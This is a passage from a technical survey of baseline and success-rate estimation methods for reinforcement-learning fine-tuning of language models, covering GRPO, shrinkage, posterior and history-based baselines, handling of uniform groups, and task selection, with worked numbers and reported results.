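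The paper's printed formula for the noise has an error in the other direction. It uses each reward's distance from the mean of the other rewards, which is N/(N − 1) times its distance from the group mean, without correcting for the difference. This overstates the noise by a factor of 4 with two attempts and 1.8 with four. On the batch above, it would give a weight of about 0.66. That shrinks too much, but its MSE of about 0.041 is still lower than that of the leave-one-out mean. The paper's weight also depends on every reward in the batch, including the one it applies to, so the update is only approximately unbiased, though one reward among hundreds should have little effect.

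### What the shrinkage baseline achieved

Zeng and colleagues took checkpoints from the training of a four-billion-parameter model, estimated each question's success rate from 128 extra attempts, and compared the baselines with that estimate. For the untrained model, they also estimated the true policy gradient from 256 answers to each of 128 questions, then measured how far the gradient from a batch of 64 questions was from this estimate. The reductions below are relative to the leave-one-out baseline.

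| | Two attempts | Four attempts | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for a perfect baseline | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Reduction in the baseline's MSE | 39.4% | 25.1% | 13.4% |
| Reduction in gradient noise that this implies | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Measured reduction in gradient error | 12.5% | 8.6% | 5.7% |

The measured reductions are all below the ceiling and shrink as the group grows, as expected, but they don't closely match the implied figures. At eight attempts, the gradient improved about three times as much as the better baseline can explain. The mismatch may come from the different models, since the method's weight is largest early in training. It may also come from a link between gradient length and reward, or from the small number of test batches (20).

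For accuracy, the most careful test trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems for 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and five random seeds per setting. These are the average final accuracies, in percent:

| Baseline | Two attempts | Four attempts | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the other tasks only | 54.19 | 56.06 | 57.22 |
| GRPO | 53.68 | 56.24 | 58.28 |
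| Leave-one-out mean | 54.49 | 56.34 | 58.31 |
| Shrinkage | 55.22 | 57.33 | 58.93 |

Shrinkage beat the leave-one-out mean in every column, by 0.7, 1.0 and 0.6 percentage points. Each gap has a standard error of 0.35 to 0.45 points, estimated from the spread across seeds, so no single column is conclusive. Together the three gaps are about three standard errors from zero, so the effect is probably real, with a size of about one percentage point.

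Other experiments gave larger gains. On Knights and Knaves, a set of puzzles about who is lying, a seven-billion-parameter model reached 75.9% on four-person puzzles with shrinkage and 58.4% without. With the eight attempts per task used there, a better baseline can reduce noise by at most 12.5%, so it is hard to credit the 17.5-point gain to the baseline alone. Two training runs can differ for many reasons, so the five-seed test is a better guide to what to expect.

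The same caution applies to the paper's measurements of gradient variance during training, which was 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% lower with shrinkage than without in four comparisons. Each comparison is between two separately trained models, which have different parameters, success rates and gradient sizes after the first update. A model that has become more certain of its answers has less noisy gradients under any baseline. Most of the paper's runs used four to eight attempts per task, and with that many attempts even a perfect baseline would reduce the variance by at most 25%.

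The paper includes a comparison on one fixed model, which avoids this problem. With four attempts per task and a weight of 0.4, shrinkage cut gradient variance by 14.7% on Knights and Knaves and by 11.8% on Countdown, an arithmetic game. The formula for E[(r − b)²], with its inputs inferred from the pass rates and the plug-in weights (0.43 and 0.41), predicts a reduction of about 15% for both. However, it also predicts that a weight near 0.8 would reduce variance more, whereas the measured variance was lowest near 0.4. The weight that minimises baseline error may therefore not minimise gradient variance.

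On an equal mixture of the two games, the reduction fell to 5.3%, although the games had nearly the same success rate. A likely reason is that the two games push the parameters in different directions, which adds noise from the choice of tasks.

### A frozen model's prediction as the target

The batch mean is a crude target because it is the same for every task. *V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead shrinks towards a separate prediction for each task. A value model, trained in advance and then frozen, reads 256 recent tasks with their results and predicts the learner's chance of success on a new one. The value model doesn't need retraining as the learner improves, because the recent results reflect the learner's current ability.

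The value model is sometimes badly wrong, so the method tests each prediction against the attempts. On a 0-to-1 scale (the paper scores attempts −1 and +1), let d be the gap between the prediction and the raw rate. The variance of a raw rate is at most 1/(4N), so its standard deviation is at most 1/(2√N). If d is within that limit, the method blames chance and uses the prediction alone as the baseline. Otherwise it gives the prediction a weight of

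w = 1/(4N · d²)

With four attempts the limit is 0.25. If the prediction is 0.5 and the raw rate is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the baseline is 0.5. If all four attempts fail, d is 0.5, w is 0.25 and the baseline drops to 0.125. The baseline is never more than 0.25 from the raw rate. Efron and Morris tried a similar cap on how far their estimates for baseball players could move.

The limit is right for tasks near p = 0.5 but too loose elsewhere. For example, if a task has p = 0.02 and a prediction of 0.25, all four attempts fail 92% of the time. The raw rate is then 0, so the gap is exactly 0.25 and the method keeps the prediction. This leaves the baseline off by 0.23, while the raw rate has a typical error of 0.07. Using the predicted rate or a batch average to estimate the noise would make the test stricter for such tasks.

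The baseline also depends on the attempt's own reward, and how much it does so varies from task to task. With a prediction of 0.5 and four attempts, the expected update, before any division by a standard deviation, is 0.91 of its proper size at p = 0.5 and 0.68 at p = 0.05. The paper bounds the bias in the baseline, but its analysis of gradient noise assumes that the baseline is independent of the answer.

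Zhang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics, keeping the total number of attempts per step constant. The fused baseline with four or eight attempts per task outperformed GRPO with 16. This is encouraging, but the runs with fewer attempts per task also covered two to four times as many tasks per step, and only the GRPO run had a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The full method, which also spends extra attempts on tasks where the test finds a conflict, improved on GRPO by more than 10% on some benchmarks.

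With one or two attempts per task, training failed to converge. The paper attributes this to the possible raw rates being so far apart that chance makes the method reject good predictions. But the method rejects predictions gradually. If the prediction is 0.9 and one of two attempts succeeds, the prediction still keeps 78% of the weight. Including the attempt's own reward in the baseline may matter as much. With a single attempt and a prediction of 0.9, the baseline is 0.9 after a success and 0.28 after a failure, so it largely follows the reward it is subtracted from.

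### Results from similar tasks

Chang, Wu and Chang (2026), in *BV-Blend*, use earlier results from similar tasks. They group the training problems in advance by the similarity of their text and keep a moving average of the rewards in each cluster. The baseline mixes the cluster's average with the task's group mean, and the method mixes the variances in the same way to get the number it divides by. The weight on history is

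w = exp(−SEM/T)

where SEM is the standard error of the cluster's average (the standard deviation of its rewards divided by the square root of the number of attempts behind it) and T is a constant.

This measures how precisely the method estimates the cluster's average, but not how far individual tasks lie from it. For example, every task in one cluster might have p = 0.4, while in another, half the tasks have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.7. Both clusters average 0.4, and because rewards are 0 or 1, their rewards have the same standard deviation. With equal numbers of attempts, the clusters get the same w. With eight attempts, the v/(v + s) rule would give history a weight of 1 in the uniform cluster and 0.17 in the divided one.

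The moving average also depends mostly on recent data, because the update, as the paper defines it, gives each new batch 90% of the weight. A batch contains only 16 tasks, so a cluster's history may consist mostly of one or two tasks from the last batch that included it.

Even so, the method averaged 51.7% over six scores on a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, against 45.5% for GRPO. Simpler weights gave lower averages. Computing w from the number of attempts alone gave 49.7%, and from the standard deviation alone 49.1%. A fixed weight of ½ gave 43.7%, which is worse than GRPO, so using history with a bad weight can do harm. It is hard to tell how much of the method's gain comes from a better estimate of p, because the method also changes the divisor and so produces a signal for uniform groups, where GRPO has none.

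### One attempt per task

With a single attempt, there is no group mean or leave-one-out mean to use as the baseline. The simplest alternative is the batch mean, whose MSE is about s. In the worked batch, this gives E[(r − b)²] = 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24, and a perfect baseline would reduce this by a third, to 0.16.

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, start from a rough estimate q for each task and correct it with the other tasks' results. They derive the weights from the best unbiased linear combination of those results. For pass/fail rewards the formula reduces to

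b = q · c, where c = Σ r/(1 − q) ÷ Σ q/(1 − q)

Both sums run over the other tasks in the batch. The factor c is the ratio of the learner's actual successes to the successes the estimates predicted, with easy tasks weighted more heavily. If the learner is doing 10% better than predicted, a task with q = 0.2 gets a baseline of 0.22 and one with q = 0.8 gets 0.88. One attempt at each task is enough, because c is a single number estimated from all the tasks together.

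The rough estimates come from the starting model, which makes 32 or 64 attempts at each training task before training begins. These estimates go out of date as the model learns, so the method multiplies every task's odds of success by a common factor, e^(1/β), refitting β to the current rewards at each step. In the main runs β settled near 0.4, which multiplies the odds by 12 and turns an initial rate of 0.2 into 0.75. Training cannot raise every task's odds by exactly the same factor, as this method assumes. A task that the starting model never solved keeps an estimate of 0 however much the model improves. A fallback rule also gives a baseline of 0 to any task that the starting model always solved, even though its success rate is probably close to 1.

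On a partly trained seven-billion-parameter model, the baseline's MSE was 69% lower than the batch mean's and also lower than that of the group mean of eight attempts. In the worked batch, the same 69% cut in the baseline's MSE would lower E[(r − b)²] from 0.24 to 0.185, very close to the 0.183 that the leave-one-out mean gives with eight attempts per task.

The training results are consistent with that. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of a four-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics benchmarks for GRPO and two variants that treat the probability ratio differently. Every run used 512 attempts per step. BASIS trained for 150 steps and the others for 300.

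| | Eight attempts per task | One attempt, no baseline | One attempt, batch mean | One attempt, BASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 19.2 | 43.1 | 47.3 |
| GPG | 49.2 | 22.7 | 46.3 | 48.3 |
| GSPO | 50.2 | 45.8 | 49.5 | 48.1 |

With two of the three objectives, BASIS came within a point of the result from eight attempts per task, in half the steps. With the third, GSPO, the plain batch mean did better than BASIS but had twice as many steps.

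Using one attempt per task during training saves less computation than it appears to, because estimating the baseline took 64 preliminary attempts at each of 17,398 tasks. That is 1.1 million attempts, compared with 76,800 in the 150 training steps. Gong and colleagues report that the preliminary attempts took a few hours on the training hardware, compared with 6 to 8 hours for a training run, and that many runs can share them. A developer who trains once would need all of that computation for a single run. Using only eight preliminary attempts per task would reduce it but more than double the baseline's MSE.

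The baseline also depends slightly on the rewards it applies to, because the method fits β to those same rewards. The method fits only one number across 512 tasks, so each reward has little influence on its own baseline. Gong and colleagues suggest fitting β to the previous batch instead, which removes the dependence but leaves β one step behind.

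## Handle groups in which every attempt has the same result

When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero. A shrinkage estimate used as the baseline is never exactly 0 or 1, so when all eight attempts at a task fail, their reward falls below the baseline and the update makes all eight answers less likely. Such groups are common. In the GRPO runs of *Train Less, Learn More*, 34% of tasks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 24% for a 7-billion-parameter model produced no success in 16 attempts. Researchers disagree about whether penalizing all the answers in these groups helps.

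### Advantages for a group of eight

Take the prior (1, 1) and a task with no history. After S successes in eight attempts, the estimate is q = (S + 1)/10. Kim and colleagues subtract q from each reward and divide by √(q(1 − q)), the standard deviation of a single result at that rate. After eight failures, q is 0.1 and the divisor is 0.3, so each failure gets −0.33. (The posterior's own standard deviation, 0.09, measures uncertainty about p. Dividing by that would give −1.1.)

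| Successes | GRPO, each success | GRPO, each failure | Posterior, each success | Posterior, each failure | Sum of the eight posterior advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | −0.33 | −2.67 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +2.00 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.53 | −0.65 | −0.87 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.50 | −2.00 | +1.50 |
| 8 | 0 | – | +0.33 | – | +2.67 |

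*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO's advantages always sum to zero, so raising one lowers others. The posterior advantages sum to zero only at four successes. With fewer successes, they push the group as a whole down, and with more, they push it up.

A task's history changes these numbers. In the earlier two-visit example, the discounted counts after the first visit were 2.5 and 6.5. If all eight attempts on the second visit succeed, each gets +0.59, because the history made eight successes unlikely. If all eight fail, each gets −0.33. After four visits with 32 failures and no success, each failure gets only −0.06. With the prior (1, 1) and no history, each failure in an all-failure group gets −0.33, however many failures came before.

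### The arguments on each side

Kim and colleagues and *Train Less, Learn More* both start from the concern that generating attempts takes a lot of compute, so a method that ignores a third of its groups seems wasteful. *Train Less, Learn More* also compared a stronger and a weaker version of GRPO at several checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-failed tasks and the relative test score. This is weak evidence about the effect of zero advantages, because a weaker model fails more training tasks and scores lower on tests however the training method handles failures.

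The counterargument is that a uniform group gives no basis for comparing attempts. *TRCA* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, sets the outcome advantage to zero in such groups because final results alone cannot rank the attempts. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes the zeros as a natural curriculum that concentrates learning on tasks the model sometimes solves. When every attempt fails, making the wrong answers less likely does not identify a correct one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) agrees that the hardest tasks most need a signal, but points out that an all-failed group has no successful attempt to reinforce.

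### The average over many groups

Write g for an attempt's gradient ∇ log π, R for the raw rate S/N and b for the baseline. Without any division, the group's update is the average of (r − b)g, which splits into two parts:

update = R(1 − R)(ḡ₁ − ḡ₀) + (R − b)ḡ

Here ḡ₁ is the average gradient of the successes, ḡ₀ that of the failures and ḡ that of the whole group. The R(1 − R) term compares right answers with wrong ones, and the (R − b) term pushes all the answers the same way. In a uniform group R is 0 or 1, so the first term is zero and only the second remains. If the baseline b is the group mean, the second term is zero too.

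The common push is not always noise. Over all possible answers g averages zero, over successes it averages ∇p/p and over failures −∇p/(1 − p). If b is fixed, an all-failed group therefore gives an average update of

b · ∇p/(1 − p)

Making wrong answers less likely pushes towards a higher success rate, because it leaves more probability for right ones. But if the learner can never solve the task, ∇p is zero and the push is pure noise.

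But an update can be unbiased without this contribution from uniform groups. The leave-one-out baseline gives an unbiased update, yet it gives every attempt in a uniform group zero advantage, because the other seven results equal the eighth. Its mixed groups supply all of ∇p on average. With a fixed baseline equal to the true p of 0.2, all-failed groups supply 4% of the expected update and mixed groups supply the rest, but the total is the same. Zero advantages in uniform groups therefore do not bias an unnormalised gradient, apart from the constant factor (N − 1)/N when the baseline is the plain group mean.

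With the prior (1, 1), using the posterior mean raises that factor from 0.875 to 0.9 for groups of eight. The factor is the same for every task, so the extra signal barely changes the expected update.

The zero signals from these groups also waste less information than they seem to. At p = 0.05, 66% of groups of eight have no successes, but by the earlier formula, which ignores differences in gradient length, even a perfect baseline would remove only an eighth of the noise. Hard tasks need many attempts because failures at them carry little information. At p = 0.05, the average gradient of the failures is one nineteenth as long as that of the successes, whatever estimate of p is used.

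### What a single batch does

An expected update of zero can still move the model. For example, a learner might never solve a task, giving wrong answer A 90% of the time and wrong answer B 10% of the time. In the one-parameter toy learner, g is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B. With an advantage of −0.33, sampling A makes A slightly less likely (an update of −0.033), and sampling B makes A much more likely (+0.3). The average update is 0.9 × (−0.033) + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0, but each update has a 90% chance of moving the policy slightly towards an even split and a 10% chance of moving it much further the other way.

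Clipping upsets this balance when the system takes several gradient steps on the same attempts. If the limit is a 20% decrease, the objective stops pushing B down once its probability has fallen from 0.10 to 0.08, and stops pushing A down once its probability has fallen from 0.90 to 0.72. Updates from B are rare but large, so they reach the limit first, and over many batches the policy spreads out. When every attempt in a group succeeds, the signs reverse and the policy concentrates on the answers that are already most likely.

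This matches what *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found about *entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy collapsed during training mainly because of tokens with positive advantages, and giving those tokens less weight controlled the collapse.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, draw on theoretical work in which baselines matter more for controlling how aggressive the updates are than for reducing noise. They prefer a baseline that is too high to one that is too low, arguing that a low one makes the model commit early to the answers it happened to sample. Their method uses the group mean as the baseline but doesn't let it fall below a minimum, so a failed attempt never gets a positive advantage, and when every attempt fails, they all get a negative one.

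They tested it by training eight-billion-parameter models to grade solutions on a four-step scale. Models trained to grade code did better on mathematics than models trained with GRPO, and those trained on mathematics did better on code. With graded rewards, GRPO can reinforce a wrong answer because it is less wrong than the others. Pass/fail rewards do not have this problem, so the result is little evidence about groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails.

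### Dividing by an estimated standard deviation

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives each success an advantage of √(failures/successes), which is +2.65 for a single success in eight attempts. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) objects that this gives the largest weight to a correct answer reached by luck rather than sound reasoning. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead amplifies the advantage of rare correct answers on hard tasks.

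An advantage of +2.65 is too large for some tasks and too small for others. Computed from the true p and standard deviation, the advantage of a success is √((1 − p)/p), which is 2 at p = 0.2, 2.65 at p = 1/8 and 4.36 at p = 0.05. The posterior advantage of +2 gives less credit to a lucky success, but too little if the task really is very hard. Neither value depends on whether the reasoning was sound.

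The table gives A₁ − A₀, the number that multiplies ∇p in a task's expected update, for eight attempts:

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of groups that are uniform | 1% | 17% | 66% |
| GRPO | 1.86 | 2.11 | 2.47 |
| Posterior, prior (1, 1), no history | 1.87 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| – of which from uniform groups | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Posterior, accurate history worth eight attempts | 1.90 | 2.26 | 3.16 |
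| – of which from uniform groups | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| True p and true standard deviation | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.59 |

With a fixed prior, the posterior pushes down every all-failed group, but its expected update on a very hard task is smaller than GRPO's. The signal from all-failed groups adds 0.23, but the smaller advantage for rare successes subtracts more. Accurate history raises the weight on hard tasks, and nearly all of the increase comes from mixed groups, where a low baseline gives each success a larger advantage.

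*Train Less, Learn More* uses the posterior mean only in uniform groups and leaves mixed groups unchanged. If the divisor is the 0.3 from the posterior, this adds 0.23 to GRPO's 2.47 at p = 0.05 and almost nothing at p = 0.5, a slight tilt towards hard tasks.

### Getting mixed results instead

A developer can also keep uniform groups out of training. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, accepts a group only if it contains at least one success and one failure, and samples more batches of tasks until enough groups qualify. If a third of groups are uniform, each update takes 1.5 times as many attempts. If 85% are uniform, a level that one run described earlier reached, each update takes nearly seven times as many.

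In expectation, DAPO's refilling keeps GRPO's weighting of tasks and makes each update larger and less noisy, but it requires more attempts. Suppose a task yields a mixed group a fraction M of the time. It then appears in the accepted batch M times as often, and each accepted group has an average update 1/M times as large as before, so the two factors cancel. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that discarding groups biases training towards a narrow band of medium-difficulty tasks. The accepted groups do come mostly from that band, but the discarded groups would have contributed zero anyway.

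GRESO (GRPO with Efficient Selective Rollout) is meant to save those attempts. According to *Selective Rollout* (2026), it uses results from earlier passes through the data to predict which tasks will give uniform groups, before the model attempts them. Kim and colleagues note that the filter is probabilistic and so lets some uniform groups through. Unlike refilling, skipping changes the weights, because a skipped task cannot produce a mixed group. A task with p = 0.2 can look hopeless after one unlucky group. *Selective Rollout* instead makes the prediction partway through the attempts and stops groups that seem likely to be uniform.

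*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) raises the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, on tasks whose groups have stopped giving a signal. The attempts then vary more, so their results are more likely to differ. But the raw rate now estimates the success rate at the higher temperature, which may differ from the learner's usual rate. These results should therefore not go into the same running counts as ordinary ones.

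Other methods distinguish between attempts that have the same result. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), EDGE-GRPO combines guided correction of errors with advantages that depend on entropy. Chang and colleagues mention RL-ZVP, which extracts a signal from uniform groups in a similar way. Neither needs extra attempts, but entropy measures the model's uncertainty, not whether an answer is right. Using these methods therefore requires evidence that rewarding a particular level of uncertainty leads to more correct answers. *TRCA* uses judgements of individual steps, which can separate a failed attempt with one mistake from one that went wrong at the start.

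For tasks the learner never solves, Cai and colleagues use worked solutions from a teacher. They sample each problem up to 256 times, train the model on the teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near the edge of its ability, and then run ordinary GRPO. After three such rounds, the share of test problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the starting models, averaged over five models. With GRPO alone, it was 0.5 points lower. The gain is large for so few worked solutions, although the sampling used to select the problems takes far more compute than a normal training step.

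### What the discounted posterior achieved

Kim and colleagues compared their discounted posterior (DBB) with GRPO, DAPO and GRESO, using eight attempts per task and the same total number of attempts for every method. All the models trained on mathematics. "Other subjects" below is an average over three tests of general knowledge, graduate-level science and varied reasoning problems. The figures are accuracies in percent:

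| | 1.7B model, mathematics | 1.7B model, other subjects | 8B model, mathematics | 8B model, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 26.55 | 22.74 | 48.99 | 51.54 |
| DAPO | 25.77 | 26.42 | 46.58 | 55.91 |
| GRESO | 26.74 | 29.83 | 46.86 | 58.83 |
| DBB | 29.98 | 32.79 | 51.31 | 59.88 |

On mathematics, DBB gained 3.4 and 2.3 points over GRPO, while DAPO and GRESO barely improved on GRPO or did worse. DAPO's result is partly due to the fixed number of attempts, since every group it discards leaves less data for the updates.

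On other subjects, DBB gained 10.1 and 8.3 points, but GRESO achieved most of that gain without changing the estimate of p. Part of the gap also comes from GRPO's weakness on these tests. On the varied reasoning problems, which account for more than half of the 10.1 points, the smaller GRPO model scored 12.7%, against 29.7% for DBB and 30.4% for a method that reuses old attempts. Each result comes from one training run per model, evaluated four times, so the differences between runs could be larger than the reported error bars.

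The DBB models wrote longer answers during training and had lower entropy, while GRPO's entropy rose quickly. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the uniform groups. They argue that pushing down failures and pushing up successes both concentrate the policy on fewer paths, which the model then follows further. The toy example suggests that only pushing up successes does this, and that all-failed groups spread the policy over more paths if they have any systematic effect.

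The lower entropy did not appear to reduce useful variety. The smaller model solved 43.7% of problems at least once in eight attempts, up from 39.8%, and the larger model solved 63.6%, up from 61.8%. More accurate single attempts would also raise these percentages, so they are only indirect evidence about variety.

DBB changes the estimate in mixed groups, the divisor and the treatment of uniform groups together. The paper has no run that keeps the new estimate in mixed groups but sets the signal in uniform groups to zero, which would isolate the effect of the disputed signal. It does test removing the divisor on the smaller model. This raised plain GRPO's accuracy on mathematics from 26.55% to 27.98%, so the method of scaling matters about as much as many proposed improvements to the baseline. DBB without the divisor reached 29.94%, nearly the same as with it.

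### The clipping control

The runs also differed in their clipping limits. GRPO, DAPO and GRESO used the usual limits, which stop pushing a token's probability further once it has fallen by 20% or risen by 28%. DBB set both limits to 98%, which almost removes them. Kim and colleagues explain that DBB's advantages do not sum to zero and produce larger gradients, so the usual limits cut off much of the signal.

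To check whether the wider limits caused the gain, they trained the smaller model with both methods under both settings. Under the usual limits, DBB had two to three times as many clipped updates as GRPO, and its accuracy dropped noticeably. Under the wide limits, DBB recovered and GRPO did not improve.

This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that loosening GRPO's clipping limits is enough to produce the gain. It also shows that the estimator is not a drop-in replacement, since a developer who swaps it in without changing the clipping may see little benefit. The gain could still come from a larger effective step size, because DBB had larger gradients under both settings, whereas the wide limits did not enlarge GRPO's. A GRPO run with a higher learning rate would test this more directly. The control was also run only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

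### AERO and the posterior on its own

*Train Less, Learn More* uses the posterior as one part of a method called AERO, which has a budget of 16 attempts per task. The model first makes eight attempts at each task. If none succeeds, it makes two more attempts at a time until one succeeds or the budget runs out. For tasks with some successes but fewer than half, AERO keeps every success and an equal number of failures. For groups whose attempts still all have the same result, it uses the posterior mean and keeps four randomly chosen attempts.

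Each update then trains on about 4.6 attempts per task instead of 16. The time per step fell from 34.3 to 19.1 minutes on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 21.5 to 10.8 minutes on the seven-billion one. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 34.0% to 34.5% on the smaller model, which could easily be chance (p-value 0.28), and from 46.9% to 48.0% on the larger one, which is borderline (0.05). The gain on programming tasks was clearer, from 23.8% to 26.4%. AERO is therefore a good way to cut training time roughly in half while keeping accuracy at least as high as GRPO's.

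The posterior contributed little of this. When the developers added only the prior to GRPO, accuracy went from 31.8% to 32.2%. This is the closest available test of the disputed signal, because the change affects only the uniform groups. The 0.4-point gain is smaller than one that the same paper could not distinguish from chance. It is also far smaller than DBB's 3.4 points, though the models and data were different. The gap suggests that DBB's advantage comes mainly from its history, its scaling or its larger updates.

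In the same experiment, gradients were about 1.5 times as long with the prior as without it. *Train Less, Learn More* presents this as a cure for a "gradient dead zone". But longer gradients are not necessarily more useful, because the common push lengthens the gradient even on impossible tasks, where the push has an expected value of zero.

### Constant baselines

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced the group mean with a constant baseline of 0 or 1. With a baseline of 0, successful answers become more likely and failures have no effect, so a group in which every attempt failed contributes nothing to training. With a baseline of 1, failed answers become less likely and successes have no effect, so every answer in that group receives the full penalty.

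In training runs on science questions, with sets of 8 and 1,024 tasks, constant baselines of 0 and 1 both gave about the same single-attempt accuracy as the group mean. This would be surprising if noise mattered much. At p = 0.2, the average squared advantage is 0.18 with a leave-one-out baseline from eight attempts, 0.2 with a baseline of 0 and 0.8 with a baseline of 1. A perfect baseline would reduce the leave-one-out figure by only an eighth. If a fourfold increase barely affects accuracy, that reduction is unlikely to produce gains of several points on its own. The result is also evidence against the worry that penalising all-failed groups does serious harm.

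Two features of the experiment limit how widely its result applies. First, Rahman and colleagues had already removed every task that the starting model solved in none or all of 16 attempts, so few hopeless tasks remained, where the push is pure noise. Second, they used each group only to update the policy that produced it, which keeps clipping from biasing the update.

Zhu and colleagues found earlier that learning only from failures worked better than the usual method. Rahman and colleagues note that those gains appeared mainly on mathematics and in the chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts. They suspect clipping may also explain part of the disagreement.

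## Choose which tasks to practise and how many attempts each gets

A baseline changes how much a learner gains from attempts it has already made. Developers also use the estimated success rate before generation starts, to decide which tasks the learner should attempt and how often. Errors do more harm at this stage, because a poor baseline mainly adds noise, whereas a poor estimate here wastes attempts on tasks that teach the learner nothing and can keep a useful task out of training.

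### Why developers look for tasks in the middle

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CurES*, asked how much one update can raise the success rate on a single task if the learner's distribution over answers may move only a small distance δ, measured by KL divergence. To a first approximation, the largest possible gain is √(2δ · I), where I depends on how strongly p responds to the parameters and how strongly the answers do. The Cramér–Rao inequality, a standard result in statistics, implies that no unbiased estimate of p from a single answer can have a variance below I. The pass/fail result is such an estimate, and its variance is p(1 − p). Therefore

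largest gain ≤ √(2δ · p(1 − p))

With δ = 0.01, the ceiling is 7 percentage points for a task at p = 0.5, 3 points at p = 0.05 and 1.4 points at p = 0.01. A task with a middling success rate may not come near its ceiling, and progress on it may not carry over to other tasks.

A second argument comes from the way GRPO scales advantages. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, point out that if GRPO divides by the sample standard deviation, the squared advantages in a mixed group always add up to N − 1, whether the group has one success or half successes. A uniform group contributes zero. The expected total is therefore N − 1 times the chance of a mixed group,

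1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

which they call the task's *learnability*. Without the division, the expected total is (N − 1) · p(1 − p). So p(1 − p) is the natural score for a system that only subtracts the mean, and the chance of mixed results is the natural score for one that also divides. With two attempts the scores agree, apart from a factor of 2. With eight they differ, as this table shows, relative to a task at p = 0.5:

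| Score | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p) | 100% | 64% | 19% |
| √(p(1 − p)) | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Chance of mixed results, N = 8 | 100% | 84% | 34% |

The last score is nearly flat across middling success rates, so with eight attempts it mostly rules out tasks with very high or very low rates. All three scores measure the size of the signal, but a large advantage is not necessarily useful.

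To test this kind of selection, Zhou and colleagues trained the model once with each difficulty estimate they were comparing, always on tasks with an estimated success rate of 0.5. Most versions learned faster than a model trained on random tasks. Their final accuracy on 500 test problems was between 67.9% and 69.8%, against 67.4% for random selection. The standard error of each score is about 2 points, so the evidence for faster learning is stronger than the evidence for a better final model.

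### Why an estimate can't simply replace p

Since p is unknown, the obvious shortcut is to put the raw rate R into p(1 − p). As noted earlier, the result is too small on average, because R² averages p² plus the variance of R:

average of R(1 − R) = p(1 − p) · (1 − 1/N)

The shortfall is half the true score with two attempts and an eighth with eight. If every task has the same N, all the scores fall in proportion and the order of their averages doesn't change. If some tasks had four attempts and others sixteen, those with four score 20% lower on average than equally difficult tasks with sixteen. Multiplying by N/(N − 1) removes this bias, but a task whose attempts all failed still scores zero. Computing the chance of mixed results from the raw rate also gives an underestimate on average. For a task with p = 0.2 and eight attempts, the true chance is 0.83, but the computed value averages 0.68.

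Plugging a posterior mean into p(1 − p) avoids the zeros but overstates the score. If the belief about p is a Beta distribution with mean q and strength n₀, the expected value of p(1 − p) is q(1 − q) · n₀/(n₀ + 1), which is less than the plug-in value q(1 − q). The overstatement is largest when the learner has made few attempts, because n₀ is then small. A mean of 0.5 may describe either a task the learner completes half the time or one it has never tried.

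The remedy is to average the score over the whole belief. For the chance of mixed results, Sha and colleagues give a closed form. Write (a)ₙ for the product a(a + 1)…(a + N − 1), with N factors. Then

expected chance = 1 − (α)ₙ/(α + β)ₙ − (β)ₙ/(α + β)ₙ

For the prior (1, 1) and eight attempts, both fractions are 8!/9! = 1/9, so the expected chance is 7/9, or 0.78. For (10, 10), each fraction is (10 · 11 · … · 17)/(20 · 21 · … · 27), or 0.011, and the expected chance is 0.98. The table adds a belief concentrated near 0 and 1:

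| Belief about p | Mean | Chance of mixed results at the mean | Expected chance | Expected p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.24 |

The same correction matters for hard tasks. With a prior of (1, 1) and eight failures in eight attempts, a task scores 0 using the raw rate, 0.57 using the posterior mean of 0.1, and 0.47 using the full belief.

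Sha and colleagues prove that, for a given mean, the expected chance always rises with the strength of the belief. Choosing the tasks with the highest scores therefore favours those with success rates known to be middling over those with uncertain success rates. This is sensible for the next batch but discourages exploring the rest of the pool.

### MoPPS: draw a rate from each task's posterior

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, encourage exploration with Thompson sampling, the bandit method described earlier. Their system, MoPPS, keeps two counts for every task, starting at (1, 1), and repeats four steps:

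1. Pick a set of candidate tasks at random.
2. For each candidate, draw a success rate from its Beta posterior.
3. Train on the tasks whose drawn rates are closest to 0.5.
4. For those tasks, multiply the old counts by λ, add 1 − λ times the starting counts, and add the new successes and failures.

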